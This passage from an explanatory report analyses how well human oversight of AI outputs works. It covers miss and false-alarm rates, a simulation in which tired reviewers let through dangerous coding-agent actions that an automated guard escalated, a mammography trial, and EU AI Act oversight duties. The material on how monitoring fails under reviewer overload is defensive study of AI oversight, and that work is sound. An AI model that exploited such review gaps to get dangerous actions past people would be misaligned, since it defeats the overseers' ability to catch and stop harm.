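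The two most capable models barely changed, so a threshold measured on one model may not hold for its replacement. The shift was not visible in the models' confidence scores. The most affected model reported an average confidence of 94 out of 100 when it wrongly rejected a recommendation and 95 when it correctly accepted one.

Such a shift moves work back to human reviewers. If the screen in the running example started flagging 20% of sound outputs instead of 10%, reviewers would receive 2,075 outputs instead of 1,085 and have about half as much time for each.

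*Beyond Accuracy* calculates that when half of the recommendations are wrong, a detailed account is worthwhile only if a missed error is at least 15 times as bad as a false alarm. If only 1% were wrong, with the same rates of missed errors and false alarms, a missed error would have to be about 1,500 times as bad.

### When more review lets more danger through

If reviewers tire, sending them more outputs could make the whole system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (Turan, 2026) explored this possibility in a simulation. Turan took 125 actions by coding agents, chosen to be difficult, and labelled 83 as dangerous enough to need a person's approval or an outright block. An automated guard scored each action's risk from 0 to 100. Actions above a cut-off went to a simulated reviewer, and the rest ran without review.

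The reviewer's chance of catching a dangerous action at review number n was

max[0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C)],

where C is the number of reviews the person can do before tiring. With C at 25, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 reviews, half of the dangerous actions by the 50th, and only 20% from the 65th onwards.

| Reviews before tiring (C) | Safest share to escalate | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if people review everything |
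|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Escalating more actions lets fewer of the guard's misses through, but escalating too many exhausts the reviewer. Even at the safest setting, a large share of the dangerous actions gets through because the guard is poor at detecting them.

Turan acknowledges that the result follows from the assumed fatigue curve. If the simulated reviewer never tired, extra reviews could only reduce the number of dangerous actions let through, so escalating everything would be safest by that measure. Nobody has fitted the curve to data from people who review agents' actions. The decline among Anthropic's testers is consistent with the curve, but they caught few dangerous commands even at the start, whereas Turan's simulated reviewer starts out perfect.

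The result also depends on the order of the queue. In the simulation, a review can only make later ones worse, so if the reviewer saw the riskiest actions first, adding low-risk ones at the end would never let more danger through. An organisation that reviews documents overnight could sort its queue this way. A coding agent that has to wait for each answer can't, so limiting how many actions it escalates matters more.

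The figures of 64% and 72% aren't targets for real queues, because two thirds of the actions in Turan's study were dangerous. In ordinary work, a guard that escalated 64% of actions would overwhelm the reviewer with harmless cases. It is more useful to limit each person's workload and test whether detection falls as they approach the limit.

Reid and colleagues recommend a maximum load per reviewer for each level of risk. If the queue exceeds that load, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. They would let automated rules handle low-risk, reversible actions, and keep human review for actions that are irreversible, unfamiliar or likely to do serious harm. They also suggest reserving some decisions for people so that they keep the skills they need to oversee the rest.

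### A trial in Swedish breast screening

The best field evidence that AI can redistribute human attention without adding false alarms comes from breast cancer screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women in Sweden to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. The AI sorted the examinations by risk and marked suspicious areas for the radiologists. One radiologist read the low-risk and intermediate-risk examinations, and two read the high-risk ones (*AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*).

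| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers detected at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |

With cancer again as the signal, d′ rises from about 2.8 to 3.0. False alarms didn't increase, so a lower threshold alone can't explain the extra detection. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, the AI also cut the radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

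The rise in detection is statistically reliable, but it may overstate how many cancers the standard method misses. The trial counted a cancer as missed if it was found between screenings. Radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the other group, but the rate of cancers found between screenings fell by only 0.21 per 1,000, which could be due to chance. Even if that rate hadn't fallen at all, the additional cancers found at screening would have raised the share detected to about 78%. Some of them would probably have appeared at the next screening or later without AI. Finding them early may still benefit patients, and the improvement held for invasive cancers.

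The trial changed both the number of readers and the information they saw, so we can't tell which change helped. A radiologist also still read every examination. The trial therefore supports using AI to decide where a second reader is worth having, but it offers no direct evidence about leaving most outputs unread, as the screen in the running example does.

### What the law and official guidance require

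Article 14 of the AI Act will require that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems while they are in use. In *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the EU postponed the Act's high-risk rules, citing delays in technical standards and in setting up national supervision. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems in the areas listed in Annex III, which include employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law. A coding agent on a developer's own computer would usually fall outside both groups.

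The Act divides duties between a system's provider and the organisation that uses it. The provider must build in suitable oversight measures or specify them for the organisation. Oversight must fit the system's risks, level of autonomy and context. The people overseeing the system must be able to recognise their own tendency to over-rely on it, override its outputs and stop it. According to a legal summary in *Challenges of Human Oversight*, the report of a 2025 research seminar edited by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues, the organisation must also assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and support them.

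None of these duties sets a maximum miss rate or a minimum review time. Guidance from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which doesn't offer a legal interpretation, calls for "appropriate and sufficient time for review" but gives no figure in minutes. It notes that confirming that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is committing an offence.

The guidance also describes Australia's Robodebt scheme, in which an automated system compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax records and produced debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many did not check them properly because their targets rewarded volume over accuracy. They had the power to object, so a rule that only guaranteed that power would not have prevented this.

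Langer, Lazar and Baum describe two ways to test compliance with Article 14. An auditor can use a checklist, for example to confirm that reviewers have had training and that a stop button exists. Or the organisation can run an experiment in which reviewers oversee the system for a set period, and measure whether they detect and override wrong outputs. A checklist takes far less work, but a team with a d′ of zero could pass it. The experiment needs expertise in research with human participants, and its results may not apply to another workplace. Langer, Lazar and Baum suggest using a checklist and adding an experiment where it leaves doubt.

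An agreement rate, such as the 97% approval rate for permission prompts, is a poor substitute for either measure. The Supervisor's guidance cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases, but that figure means little without the system's error rate.

### Which figures to report

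An organisation would have to report hit rates and false-alarm rates for the automated screen, the human reviewers and the whole process to show that its oversight works. In the running example, if the screen's mistakes are unrelated to the reviewers', the rates would be as follows.

| | Screen | Reviewers, on what the screen sends them | Whole process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs judged | 10,000 | 1,085 | 10,000 |
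| Hit rate | 95% | 96% | 91% |
| False-alarm rate | 10% | 41% | 4% |

The reviewers are using the best threshold for a queue in which problems are common, and the process as a whole wrongly stops only 4% of sound outputs. The reviewers' figures alone could suggest that they object far too often. Their hit rate of 96% also leaves out the five problems they never saw, so it overstates the share of problems that the whole process catches.

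A useful regulatory standard would limit both the miss rate and the false-alarm rate, because reviewers could meet a minimum hit rate alone by flagging nearly everything. The organisation should also state the base rate it estimates and how much worse it considers a miss than a false alarm, so that others can check whether its threshold for flagging follows from them.

The figures should be reported with confidence intervals and with the number and kinds of planted problems used to calculate them. Reid and colleagues propose comparing what reviewers catch under their normal workload with what people find in the same cases when they have enough time, which would show how much the workload reduces detection. Reporting hit rates and false-alarm rates separately for the start and end of a shift would show whether reviewers are tiring, and whether tiredness affects their sensitivity or their threshold.

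A few long reviews can raise the average review time enough to hide many outputs that nobody read. At 240 words a minute, reading a 600-word output takes two and a half minutes. If the median review of such outputs lasts 40 seconds, reviewers reading at that speed must have left at least half of them partly unread. The organisation should report the median and spread of review times for each type of output, separately for outputs that reviewers flagged and those they passed. It should also report how many decisions each reviewer makes per hour, how many outputs reached the deadline without a decision, and whether the system then released or held them.

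Such figures could be collected under the revised AI Act. Providers of high-risk systems must keep a plan for monitoring them after release, and the European Commission has to publish guidance and a template by 2 September 2027, as the law firm Steptoe explains in *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. The template could include both error rates and review times. Much of this information comes from the organisations that use the systems, so providers would need an agreement with them to collect it.

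Langer, Lazar and Baum leave open how often to repeat the tests, but mention updates to the AI and changes of staff as possible occasions. An update can change how common problems are and how easy they are to spot, and a new screening step can change which problems reach human reviewers. Results from before any of these changes would no longer show how many problems the current process misses.
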